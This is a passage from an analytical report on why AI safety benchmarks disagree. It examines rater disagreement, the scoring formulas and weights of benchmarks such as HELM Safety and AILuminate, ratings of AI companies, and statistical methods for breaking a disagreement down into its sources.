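| D3 | Offensive comments | about 4,300 | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| CREHate | Toxic comments | about 1,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% |
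| Severity | Harmful topics | about 1,400 | 1.6% | 3.3% |

Cultural zone and demographics each improved the model's fit significantly in six of the eight datasets, but each reduced the unexplained variation in raters' general harshness by only about 5% on average. About 95% of the variation in general harshness is therefore between people from the same cultural zone, and the same is true for people with the same demographics. If the difference between two equally large groups explained 5% of the variation, a random member of the harsher group would be harsher than a random member of the other about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

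Even the 5% for culture depends heavily on CulturalFrames. Raters from each culture scored a different set of images in that dataset, so differences between the images may look like differences between cultures. The average for the other seven datasets is 3.2%.

Two cultures can be equally harsh on average and still object to different things. One comment in D3 expressed disgust at the Roman Catholic Church and asked when it would wise up. All five raters from countries with traditional values considered it offensive, but none of the eight from countries with secular values did. Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four groups by their values and looked for items that probably only one group would consider unsafe. Roughly 10% of items in most of the datasets qualified, or about 3% under a stricter threshold.

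Chance probably accounts for some of these items. Suppose 40% of people in each of two groups consider an item unsafe, and five people from each group rate it. Under the study's looser threshold, the item has about a 27% chance of counting as culturally sensitive, even though the groups hold identical views. The risk is much lower for items that nearly everyone considers safe. Saakyan and colleagues call their figures a rough estimate.

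They also tested whether language models could stand in for the missing raters. On D3, the only one of the three tested datasets that had ratings from all four groups of countries, the models did not consistently beat a rule that labels everything unsafe. Language models are therefore a poor substitute for the raters a benchmark has left out.

### Disagreement among experts

Employing experts should reduce slips, but it doesn't guarantee agreement. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 answers from four language models to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute session to practise and compare ratings, each psychiatrist scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC):

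$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rater}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

The share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the answers ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities. By convention, anything below 0.40 counts as poor. The table gives the average scores for four of the qualities.

| Quality | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C | ICC |
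|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 |
| Severity of potential harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 |

The three psychiatrists disagreed more about answers on suicide than about answers on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Scores were on average 0.60 points from the psychiatrists' mean for suicide and 0.46 for ADHD. This difference is statistically significant but small on a five-point scale.

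Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists and concluded that each worked from a coherent professional framework. Psychiatrist A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. B cared most about whether it would encourage the person to seek help, and C about whether it suited the person's culture and circumstances. On this account, their disagreement is about values, and further training would produce agreement only if some of them gave up their own standards.

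The scores for boundaries are the main evidence that raters A and C disagree on principle about what a chatbot owes its users. C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, and explained that a high score required the chatbot to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

The disagreement may also come from a gap in the rubric. A score of 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role, while a 2 is for answers that have no disclaimer and stray into diagnosis or treatment. An answer that has no disclaimer but only recommends seeing a doctor fits neither description, and A and C seem to have interpreted the rubric differently here. They might well have given the same score if the rubric had covered this case, although they would probably still have disagreed about what it should require.

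The harm scores fit the explanation less well. Jafari and colleagues take C's high scores to mean that C considered the answers more dangerous, consistent with a generally demanding outlook. But on their rubric a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C rated the answers as less harmful than the other two psychiatrists did. Either C was lenient about harm and strict about most other things, or C used the scale backwards by mistake. The psychiatrists rated each answer only once, so the study can't show how often they would have contradicted their own scores. Only one psychiatrist represented each framework, so it also can't separate the framework's effect from the individual's. Jafari and colleagues present their result as proof that such disagreement can occur, and call for replication with other experts.

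By contrast, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found only small consistent differences between the physicians who judge whether answers meet stated criteria in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice. Most of the variance (81.8%) was specific to the case. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high where missing information could have resolved the uncertainty, whereas genuine medical ambiguity made no difference. Such missing information resembles the "impossibility" that Harvey and colleagues describe, but it explains only about 3% of the variance. Narrow criteria may leave less room for personal frameworks than a five-point scale for empathy.

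### Splitting harm into narrower questions

In a pilot study for *SciHazard*, their benchmark of dangerous scientific requests, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that experts agreed poorly when they gave an answer a single score for harm. They suspected that the experts were weighing two things differently, so they tried to reduce disagreement by asking about each separately. Executability is how nearly complete and workable the instructions are, and net-new risk is how much the answer adds to what anybody could easily find. Detailed instructions for something fairly harmless score high on executability, while a vague account of an obscure weapon might score high only on net-new risk.

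In the main study, three doctoral candidates from the relevant field rated each of 173 answers. They scored executability and net-new risk from 1 to 4, then overall harm from 1 to 5. Li and colleagues also calculated a composite for each rater:

$$S = H \cdot R \cdot \frac{E + N}{8}$$

$E$ is executability, $N$ is net-new risk, $R$ is 0 if the model refused and 1 if it did not, and $H$ is how hazardous the request is, from 1 to 5.

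| Score | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Overall harm, judged directly | 0.568 |
| Executability | 0.811 |
| Net-new risk | 0.768 |
| Composite | 0.832 |

The composite's alpha exaggerates how well the experts agreed. A committee of three language models set $H$, so every expert's composite for a given answer contains the same $H$. If $H$ were spread evenly from 1 to 5 and no model refused, the composites of two experts who picked $E$ and $N$ at random would still have a correlation of about 0.65. The 173 requests were all high-risk, so the real spread of $H$ was probably narrower and the effect smaller. The figures for executability and net-new risk don't have this problem, and they are clearly higher than the 0.568 for overall harm.

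However, the scales differed in wording as well as breadth. Each level of executability and net-new risk had a written description, while the levels of overall harm had only labels such as "moderate harm", with general guidelines from OpenAI for reference. Clearer wording might have raised agreement on overall harm without splitting it into separate scales. Every answer also went through two rounds of cross-review, which could have brought the experts' scores closer together. Separate scales with detailed descriptions don't guarantee agreement either, since the psychiatrists had eight of them and still disagreed. The subject may matter more, because an expert can look up whether a procedure is complete or already public, but not whether a reply is empathetic enough.

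Higher agreement doesn't show that the new scores are a more valid measure of harm. Li and colleagues found that their automated version of the composite matched the experts' composite much better than four existing methods. But the automated version uses the same formula and the same kind of hazard rating as the experts' composite, which gives it an advantage over the other methods. A test on 200 answers provides better evidence. The researchers changed critical values so that the procedures would no longer work, and the automated score fell by 27%, while scores from a language model that judged overall harm directly barely changed. This suggests that the automated score responds to executability, but not that executability and net-new risk together capture harm.

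The formula also settles the question the experts disagreed on. If the requests are equally hazardous, an answer with complete instructions that anybody could find ($E = 4$, $N = 1$) gets the same composite as a novel answer with most of the steps missing ($E = 1$, $N = 4$). One expert might consider the first far more dangerous, and another the second. They can agree on all four scores and still disagree about which answer is worse, but the composite doesn't record that disagreement.

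## Weights: how sub-scores become one safety score

When benchmark makers combine sub-scores for weapons, bias or privacy into one safety score, they set how much each counts relative to the others. SciHazard's formula does the same on a smaller scale. Differences in weights account for only 6% of the disagreement among ESG ratings, but that figure depends on how a firm's category scores relate to one another, so it may not hold for AI safety.

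### Two current composites

The HELM Safety leaderboard averages the scores from five existing benchmarks, weighting them equally (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024, *HELM Safety*). Each score ranges from 0 to 1, with higher meaning safer. For BBQ, the score is the share of multiple-choice questions answered correctly. For HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and XSTest, it is the average verdict of two language models.

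Weighting benchmarks equally can still weight prompts and harms unequally. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 prompts and XSTest has 450, so one prompt in the first counts 4.5 times as much as one in the second. Four of the five benchmarks test violence, but only two test fraud.

AILuminate instead pools the answers to all its prompts, and its 12 hazards have equal numbers of prompts, so each has a weight of one twelfth. The reference system behind its grades combines the two best-scoring models that have fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. Ghosh and colleagues use the worse of the two models' scores as the reference, which guarantees that at least two such models earn "Good" or better and makes "Good" harder to earn as small open models improve. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* accordingly describes "Good" as a competitive level of safety given the present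 state of the art.

AILuminate also grades each hazard separately, against the reference system's score for that hazard. Suppose the reference system violates the standard in 5% of answers on specialised advice and 0.2% on weapons. A model that violates it in 2% of answers on each would earn "Very Good" for advice and "Poor" for weapons. AILuminate calculates the overall grade from the pooled answers, so averaging the hazard grades won't reproduce it.

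MLCommons has released a draft of a separate benchmark for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. It measures how far a model's safety falls under attack, and the result does not affect the model's AILuminate safety grade.

### Nominal and effective weights

A sub-score's nominal weight is its weight in the formula. Its influence on the differences between models' total scores also depends on how much the models differ on that sub-score. If every model scores 0.97 on a benchmark, that benchmark adds the same amount to every total and cannot affect the ranking, whatever its nominal weight.

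One way to measure the influence is to split the variance of the total, as Berg and colleagues did for the gap between two ESG ratings. If $T$ is the total, $x_j$ a sub-score and $w_j$ its nominal weight, the effective weight is

$$e_j = \frac{w_j \operatorname{Cov}(x_j, T)}{\operatorname{Var}(T)}$$

and the effective weights add up to 1. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the HELM Safety sub-scores of six models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, R1 and Grok-4. The last column below applies the formula to them.

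| Benchmark | Nominal weight | Lowest and highest score | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 20% | 0.40 and 0.98 | 82% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20% | 0.92 and 1.00 | 9% |
| BBQ | 20% | 0.93 and 0.99 | 5% |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 20% | 0.96 and 1.00 | 4% |
| XSTest | 20% | 0.95 and 0.99 | Under 1% |

HarmBench accounts for most of the differences in the safety scores because the other benchmarks are nearly saturated for these models. Three of those benchmarks were also nearly saturated in the larger pool of models that Stewart and colleagues studied. If someone who cares a lot about needless refusals raised XSTest's weight to 60% and cut the others to 10% each, the six models would stay in the same order.

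Effective weights depend on which models are being scored. When HELM Safety started in 2024, Kaiyom and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo did poorly on BBQ and Mixtral did poorly on SimpleSafetyTests, so those benchmarks still separated some models. They also warned that the best models' high scores might indicate saturation. The formula has stayed the same since then, but the total may now mainly measure something different.

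Rescaling every sub-score to the same standard deviation, as Berg and colleagues did with whole ESG ratings, would give the saturated benchmarks more influence. It would also magnify noise. A difference of 0.012 on XSTest, or about five prompts out of 450, would count as much as a difference of 0.21 on HarmBench. With these six models, Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score would almost match Claude Sonnet 4.5's, even though Gemini scored 0.65 on HarmBench and Claude scored 0.92. Harder prompts would address saturation better than rescaling.

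### When a change of weights changes the ranking

Weights had little effect on ESG disagreement partly because firms that score well with an agency in one category tend to score well with it in others. The importance of this can be seen in a case with two sub-scores, $x$ and $y$, both rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. One rater computes $0.7x + 0.3y$ and the other $0.3x + 0.7y$. They use identical sub-scores and differ only in their weights. If the sub-scores have a correlation of $\rho$, the two totals have a correlation of

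$$\frac{0.42 + 0.58\rho}{0.58 + 0.42\rho}$$

| Correlation between the sub-scores | Correlation between the totals |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 0.72 |
| −0.42 | 0.44 |
| −0.5 | 0.35 |
| −0.7 | 0.05 |

If the two sub-scores have a correlation of 0.5, raters with nearly opposite priorities still largely agree, because a model that does well on one usually does well on the other. With the same difference in weights but a correlation of −0.5, the raters agree less than any two of the six ESG agencies did.

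Refusal and over-refusal are the obvious candidates for a negative correlation. Desai and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.42 between benchmarks of the two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found about −0.7 between particular pairs. If one rater weighted refusal at 0.7 and over-refusal at 0.3, and another did the reverse, their totals would correlate at only about 0.44 given the first figure, or 0.05 given the second. These results are inferred from the formula, not measured, and they assume that models differ widely on both qualities. Still, they are a good reason not to apply the 6% to AI safety.

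Existing composites hardly show this effect. AILuminate leaves out over-refusal, and HELM Safety includes it only through the safe prompts in XSTest, on which current models score almost the same. Disagreement about how much over-refusal matters therefore shows up mostly in whether a benchmark tests for it. If more benchmarks tested for both harmful responses and over-refusal, the disagreement would show up in the weights.

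Models can also rank differently on other qualities. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, collected public evidence on ten models, including scores for resistance to a single attack, resistance to 100 attempts, sycophancy and privacy. Claude Opus 4.5 has the highest unweighted mean of these four scores, at 0.745, and Llama 4 is fourth, at 0.665. But Llama 4 has the best score for 100 attempts. If that score had 52% of the weight instead of 25%, and the other three shared the rest equally, Llama 4 would come first.

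That result shows how the arithmetic works, but it is weak evidence of which model is safer, because eight of the ten scores for 100 attempts, including Llama 4's, are indirect estimates and the sources used different tests. Ulurmak and Kurban advise against ranking the models and argue that any weights should depend on the decision being made. A bank whose chatbot faces persistent attackers could justify giving half the weight to repeated attempts, but a company with an internal writing assistant probably could not.

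### Compensation

A weighted sum lets a good score in one category make up for a bad one in another. *The Signal in the Noise* (Berg, Jay and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a firm that scores 60 for its treatment of women and 20 for its treatment of LGBTQ+ people, an average of 40. The firm asks the rating agency whether it may discriminate a little more against women and a little less against LGBTQ+ people, as long as the average stays at 40. Most people would find the question unacceptable, since treating one group properly doesn't justify mistreating another, but scores of 50 and 30 produce the same rating. With a linear formula, one could also calculate how much more carbon dioxide a company may emit, without lowering its rating, for each woman it adds to its board.

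Safety totals allow the same trade-off. A model that gave ten violating answers in each of AILuminate's 12 hazards would get the same overall grade as one that gave 120 violating answers about weapons and none about anything else, because both would violate the standard in 1% of their 12,000 answers. A developer could offset more violating answers about weapons with fewer about copyright.

The plain mean in HELM Safety also lets an almost useless model score well. Suppose a model refuses every open-ended request but answers BBQ's multiple-choice questions as well as GPT-5 does. It would score 1.00 on three benchmarks, 0.97 on BBQ, and 0.44 on XSTest if each refusal of a safe prompt scored 0. Its mean would be 0.88, higher than R1's (0.87) and Grok-4's (0.84).

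Letting a good sub-score offset a bad one is sometimes reasonable. Many people would accept slightly more copyright violations in return for far fewer answers that help with weapons. Berg and colleagues make a similar point about companies, but add that people are unlikely to accept such trades at a constant rate. A linear total nevertheless applies one fixed rate to every model and every reader.

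### Alternatives to a weighted total

A minimum for each sub-score prevents high scores on some hazards from offsetting a very low score on another. For example, a benchmark could fail any model that violates the standard in more than 1% of its answers on any one hazard. AILuminate's 0.1% limit for an "Excellent" rating applies to answers pooled across hazards, so it permits 12 violations in 12,000 answers, and all 12 could concern weapons.

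If a model has to meet a minimum standard on every hazard, it can fail by chance. Suppose the limit is 1% and the model's true rate of unsafe responses is 0.5% for every hazard. With 12 hazards and 1,000 prompts each, it still has about a 15% chance of exceeding the limit on at least one, and adding hazards raises that chance. A pass-or-fail result also doesn't show by how much a model missed the limit, and somebody still has to choose the limits.

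Weighting violations by severity addresses a different defect, which is that AILuminate counts an answer that helps make nerve gas and an answer that reproduces song lyrics as one violation each. Ghosh and colleagues list graded judgements, instead of yes or no, as a possible improvement. Severity weights would make the total reflect what most people worry about, but they depend on the kind of judgement human raters disagree about. They also make the total less stable. If one weapons violation counts as much as 100 copyright violations, a few unlucky answers can decide a model's rank. Good results in one category can also still offset bad results in another, though at a different rate.

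The remaining option is to publish separate scores and no total. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* recommends keeping behaviours separate, though it accepts that a composite can be enough for some purposes. Separate scores can support the claim that one model is better at refusing cybercrime requests, but a total can't.

A profile doesn't give a complete ranking. Without weights, one can call a model safer than another only if it does at least as well on every sub-score and better on at least one. This rule ranks five of the 15 pairs among the six models above. It places GPT-5 above Grok-4, but it can't rank GPT-5 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Gemini is 0.01 ahead on AnthropicRedTeam and 0.02 ahead on XSTest but behind on at least one other sub-score. Developers can also quote whichever scores make their models look best. Ghosh and colleagues wanted a single grade because buyers without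 technical training have to make a yes-or-no decision.

Letting users vote wouldn't settle the order either. *The Signal in the Noise* applies to models a paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the 18th century. A hospital prefers model A to B and B to C, a school prefers B to C and C to A, and a software firm prefers C to A and A to B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Official weights would produce an order, but only by deciding in advance how much each user's priorities count.

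### Two indexes of AI companies

Weights matter in ratings of AI developers too. These ratings assess companies, not models, so a good grade is no evidence that a particular model is harmless.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. A panel of seven experts gives each company a letter grade in each domain, though not every expert grades every domain. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converts the letters to numbers, averages them within each domain, and then averages the six domain scores with equal weights. HELM Safety is one of nine indicators in the Current Harms domain, so if the experts weighted those nine equally, it would account for about 2% of a company's overall score.

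*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) presents ratings by SaferAI, another nonprofit. The ratings cover only the published frameworks in which 12 companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. SaferAI scores each framework on 65 criteria with fixed weights, grouped into four dimensions that count equally. Its nominal and effective weights also differ, because scores for risk governance range from 7% to 49% and those for risk analysis only from 5% to 28%, so governance does more to separate the companies.

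Five companies appear in both.

| Company | Future of Life Institute, overall (out of 4.3) | Future of Life Institute, Safety Frameworks domain | SaferAI, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 | C− | 21% |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | 16% |

The rankings differ only in the order of Google DeepMind and Meta. SaferAI's ratings place Meta ahead, but that order depends on the weights. Meta leads in three dimensions and trails by seven points in the fourth, risk treatment, which covers safeguards and monitoring. Raising the weight of risk treatment from 25% to 35% would put Google DeepMind ahead. In the Future of Life Institute's index, Google DeepMind has the better grade in all six domains, so no choice of domain weights could put Meta ahead.

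Stelling and colleagues attribute a similar difference in an earlier edition of the index to scope, since other assessments also consider matters such as research output. Scope probably explains most of the difference here too, but not all of it. The Safety Frameworks domain uses SaferAI's own set of indicators and draws on its evidence, and there too the institute's experts placed Google DeepMind above Meta. They may have weighted the indicators or judged the same commitments differently from SaferAI. They may also have read newer documents, because their evidence runs to June 2026 and both companies had revised their frameworks. SaferAI has since updated the ratings in the table, in July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute.

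Outsiders can't tell which of these explanations is right, because the institute keeps each expert's grades confidential and sets no weights within a domain. Two experts could differ because of their priorities or because of how they read the evidence. SaferAI, by contrast, publishes its weights and its reasons for every score, so a reader can change a weight and recalculate.

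## How to find which source of disagreement dominates

To find out why two benchmarks disagree, an analyst needs the prompts, the models' answers and both judges, and has to change one part of the measurement at a time. The published scores alone are not enough. Researchers have tried most of the necessary steps separately, but the full procedure below is adapted from the ESG method and is not an established test.

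### Comparing two benchmarks step by step

If two benchmarks disagree about whether Model X is safer than Model Y, the cause may be chance, since models rarely give exactly the same answer twice. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) collected three sets of answers from each model and scored each set three times. Collecting new answers to the same questions produced 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as rescoring the same answers. An analyst who only rescores the same answers will therefore underestimate how much a ranking can change by chance.

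If the rankings still differ with fresh answers, the analyst can look for the cause in four steps:

1. Sort the prompts of both benchmarks into one list of categories. This requires the prompts themselves, because a heading such as "violence" can cover quite different requests. Any category that only one benchmark tests contributes to scope divergence.
2. Have each judge score the answers to both sets of prompts in the shared categories. This requires saved answers from the same models under the same settings, and each judge's exact version, instructions and cutoff.
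3. Calculate a score for each shared category and combine the scores with one set of weights. This requires each benchmark's formula or, if the benchmark pools its answers, the number of prompts in each category.
4. Compare what remains. If the categories, judge and weights are the same, the remaining difference comes from the choice of prompts within categories, or from chance. Separating these two requires several answers to each prompt.

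An analyst can reuse some existing answers. Desai and colleagues released their 53 models' outputs and scores for individual prompts. Each benchmark's judge would still have to score answers from the other benchmarks, which isn't always possible. For example, a judge that looks for refusals can't score answers to a multiple-choice test.

In step 2, every judge has to score every answer, which statisticians call a crossed design. A supplementary experiment by Zhang shows how misleading an uncrossed design can be. Zhang divided 12 wordings of the judge's instructions among three judges, so that each used only four. GLM-5 found 14.2% of the answers harmful and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 7.9%, so GLM-5 looked almost twice as strict. But Claude had used all 12 wordings in the main experiment, and its rates under GLM-5's four wordings averaged 17.0%, so Claude was the stricter judge when both had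 the same instructions.

Rescoring can also rule out the judge as the main source of disagreement. In *EmbodiSafety*, replacing the judge barely changed the scores, while the five models' scores ranged from 13.1% to 61.5% on one set of tasks. If another benchmark ranked those models very differently, the choice among the three judges tested could not be the main reason.

The four steps explain the gap between one model's two scores. To explain a difference in rankings, the analyst repeats them for every model and calculates the covariance, across models, of each part of the gap with the whole gap, as Berg and colleagues did for firms.

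### When the order of the changes matters

In a hypothetical example, a model has a published score of 0.90 on one benchmark, which uses prompt set 1 and judge 1, and 0.50 on another, which uses prompt set 2 and judge 2. Higher scores mean safer answers. An analyst has each judge score the model's answers to both prompt sets.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt set 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Prompt set 2 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

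The published gap is $0.90 - 0.50 = 0.40$. If the analyst changes the judge first, the score falls from 0.90 to 0.80, so the judge accounts for 0.10 and the prompts for the other 0.30. If the analyst changes the prompts first, the score falls from 0.90 to 0.70, and changing the judge then lowers it to 0.50, so the prompts and the judge each account for 0.20.

Neither order is more correct than the other. The Shapley method, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains from cooperation, averages over all the possible orders:

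$$\text{judge} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.10 + 0.20) = 0.15, \qquad \text{prompts} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.30 + 0.20) = 0.25$$

The results depend on the order because the second judge is harsher on prompt set 2 than on prompt set 1. The extra 0.10 of harshness comes from the combination of judge and prompts. The Shapley method splits this equally between the two by convention, so the split doesn't show how much each one caused. An analyst should therefore also report the range for the judge, 0.10 to 0.20.

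Interactions of this kind can be large. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) compared several ways of prompting automated judges on tasks such as translation and mathematics. The choice of judge accounted for 8.7% of the variance in scores, the prompting strategy for 1.2%, and the interaction between them for 5.6%, so the effect of changing the strategy depended heavily on which judge used it.

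An analyst can change three parts, such as the judge, the prompts and the weights, in six possible orders, and needs eight scores to cover them all. Four parts require 16 scores. Changing the weights requires only new arithmetic, but every new combination of prompts and judge requires new verdicts.

The 0.25 attributed to the prompts still includes both scope and the choice of prompts within categories. Suppose a quarter of prompt set 2 asks for medical advice, which prompt set 1 doesn't cover. On those prompts the model scores 0.40 with judge 1 and 0.20 with judge 2. On the rest it scores 0.80 and 0.60. Without the medical prompts, the gap between the benchmarks shrinks from 0.40 to $0.90 - 0.60 = 0.30$, so scope accounts for 0.10. Averaging over both orders then attributes 0.15 of the remaining gap to the judge and 0.15 to the choice of prompts.

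In this example the judge's share stays at 0.15 because the judges differ by 0.20 on both parts of prompt set 2. If they had disagreed mainly about medical advice, removing those prompts would have reduced the judge's share too. The 0.15 for the choice of prompts may still include some weight divergence. If one benchmark has mostly cybercrime prompts and the other mostly fraud, their pooled scores weight the two categories differently, and only step 3 removes that difference.

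### Many models and judges at once

Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, extends this kind of analysis to many models, prompts and judges. Classical test theory treats measurement error as a single quantity. Generalizability theory divides it among sources such as raters, test questions and occasions, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains. For a safety benchmark, the score that judge $j$ gives model $m$'s answer to prompt $i$ is

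$$X_{mij} = \mu + \nu_m + \nu_i + \nu_j + \nu_{mi} + \nu_{mj} + \nu_{ij} + \varepsilon_{mij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\nu_m$ is the model's general standing, $\nu_i$ is how easy the prompt is to answer safely, and $\nu_j$ is how lenient the judge is in general. The terms with two subscripts are interactions. For example, $\nu_{mj}$ is positive if the judge is more lenient with this model than with others. The last term is whatever remains.

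When the same judges score two models on the same prompts, every term without an $m$ cancels out of the difference between them, as a single judge's general strictness does. With $n_i$ prompts and $n_j$ judges, the error variance that matters for comparing models is

$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{\sigma^2_{mi}}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mj}}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\varepsilon}}{n_i n_j}$$

Adding prompts reduces the first and last terms but not the middle one, which only more judges can reduce.

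Zhang's main experiment can serve as an example, with the 12 wordings in place of 12 judges. A standard analysis of variance of the published harm rates for the six models gives these components:

| Source | Variance (squared percentage points) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 77.1 | 72.4% |
| Wording | 16.2 | 15.2% |
| Model by wording | 13.3 | 12.4% |

The average rate across the six models was 5.7% under the most lenient wording and 17.6% under the strictest. That difference in strictness produces the 15.2% and cannot change the order of the models. The 12.4%, which can change their order, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.6 points for one model's rate and about 5.1 points for the gap between two models. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 16.0% and 14.1%, so a change of wording can easily reverse their order. DeepSeek V3 averaged 26.2% and had the highest rate under every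 wording.

Some of the 12.4% widens the gaps between models without changing their order, so the analyst should count the reversals as well as calculate the variance.

Anand applied generalizability theory to about 350,000 verdicts on answers to general chat prompts. Nine automated judges scored 42 systems, made up of 14 models with three sets of instructions each. A natural measure of reliability is the share of variance that reflects real differences between the systems. If a single judge scores an unlimited number of prompts, this share approaches

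$$\frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_{mj}}$$

For MT-Bench, the limit was 0.60 when Anand included all nine judges, among them an outdated one and a deliberately weak one, and 0.80 with only the six current judges. A reliability figure therefore means little without a list of the judges used to calculate it.

The limit also depends on the judges' task. In a smaller test, Anand asked them to choose the better of two answers instead of giving a score, and the limit rose to 0.986. The judges then hardly differed in which systems they favoured, but the order of the answers now affected the results, with a system winning 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. None of these figures come from safety benchmarks, so they illustrate the method but don't show how reliable safety rankings are.

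Judges can account for much of the variance in scores without changing how models rank. Messing attributed 73% of the variance on AILuminate answers to judges. Of that, 43.8 percentage points came from differences in their general strictness, which don't affect comparisons between models. Another 16.7 came from their disagreement about particular answers, and 12.4 from their different reactions to the wording of the instructions. Messing's analysis has no term for the interaction between model and judge, so it can't show how much judges affect the rankings.

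*CyclicJudge* (2026) has a similar limitation. It attributes more than 94% of the variance in MT-Bench scores to the choice of judge, but it calculates this separately for each model, so the figure combines a judge's general strictness with its strictness toward that particular model. *Skewed Score* (2025) presents a method for estimating the effects of models and judges together, with a range of uncertainty for each, but demonstrates it only on simulated data.

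### Noise, unclear rules and values

Variance components can show that human raters disagree, but not whether they made mistakes, read an unclear rule differently or hold different values. To help separate these causes, the analyst can ask the raters to rate the same answers again, then clarify the rule, and finally check whether the remaining disagreement correlates with stable traits of the raters.

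**Repeating the rating.** People who label an answer "unsafe" one day and "safe" two weeks later will also disagree with other people, even if they all share the same values. Suppose one rater would flag an answer with probability $p$ and another with probability $q$. If their labels are independent on each occasion, then

$$D_{\text{between}} = D_{\text{within}} + (p - q)^2$$

where $D_{\text{between}}$ is how often they disagree with each other and $D_{\text{within}}$ is how often, on average, each disagrees with their own earlier label. If $p$ is 30% and $q$ is 70%, each rater contradicts their own earlier label 42% of the time, and they disagree with each other 58% of the time. Only the difference of 16 points reflects a stable difference between them.

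In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 people in the United States label 50 items for each of four tasks, then label them again two weeks later. The table shows how often their labels disagreed.

| Task | With their own earlier label | With another person's label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 25.6% | 31.7% | 6.1 points |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 30.8% | 36.4% | 5.6 points |
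| Does one sentence follow from another? | 27.4% | 41.4% | 14.0 points |
| Does a word refer to something? | 19.5% | 23.8% | 4.3 points |

We would expect inconsistency in each person's own ratings to produce about four fifths of the disagreement between people about offensive language. This share is probably lower for ordinary text, because the researchers chose items on which earlier raters had disagreed.

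The largest stable difference between raters is in judging whether one sentence follows from another, and different values seem unlikely to explain it. Raters may have interpreted the instructions differently and kept the same interpretation both times. Repeating the rating can therefore identify noise, but a stable difference between raters is not by itself evidence that their values differ.

Abercrombie and colleagues expected that raters would disagree with each other on subjective items but each give consistent answers, while on ambiguous items they would both disagree with each other and answer inconsistently. Two experts labelled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their labels had no significant relationship with agreement between raters or with each rater's consistency. The experts also agreed poorly with each other, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47.

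Few researchers use this test. In an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 that reported repeat ratings. Very few of the researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed had collected repeat ratings.

The test is easier to run with automated judges. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ran each of its judges ten times on the same answers. Scores from different judges had a standard deviation two to four times as large as repeated scores from one judge, so most of the disagreement was systematic. But consistency alone is little evidence that a judge is accurate. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated regulated advice into five other languages, GPT-4o-mini's safety verdicts matched across languages every time, apparently because it gave every answer the same verdict.

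If people disagree because a rule is unclear, a more detailed rule should make their labels agree more. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 60 people to three groups and had them all label the same 200 Twitter posts.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | 73.9% | 0.20 |
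| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (short definition) | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did not increase agreement. People who received it disagreed about much the same posts as those who gave their personal opinion, so they probably filled the gaps in the definition with their own views. A safety benchmark that gives its raters one sentence on what counts as harmful may get the same result.

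The detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement about labels, but unclear wording may not have caused it. Because Röttger and colleagues assigned people at random, those with the detailed guidelines would probably have disagreed as much as the other raters if asked for their personal opinion. They agreed on what the rule required, but some may have thought it a bad rule. An analyst could separate unclear wording from differing values by asking every rater whether an answer breaks the rule and whether the rule should forbid it. If raters agreed on the first question but disagreed on the second, that would suggest their values differ.

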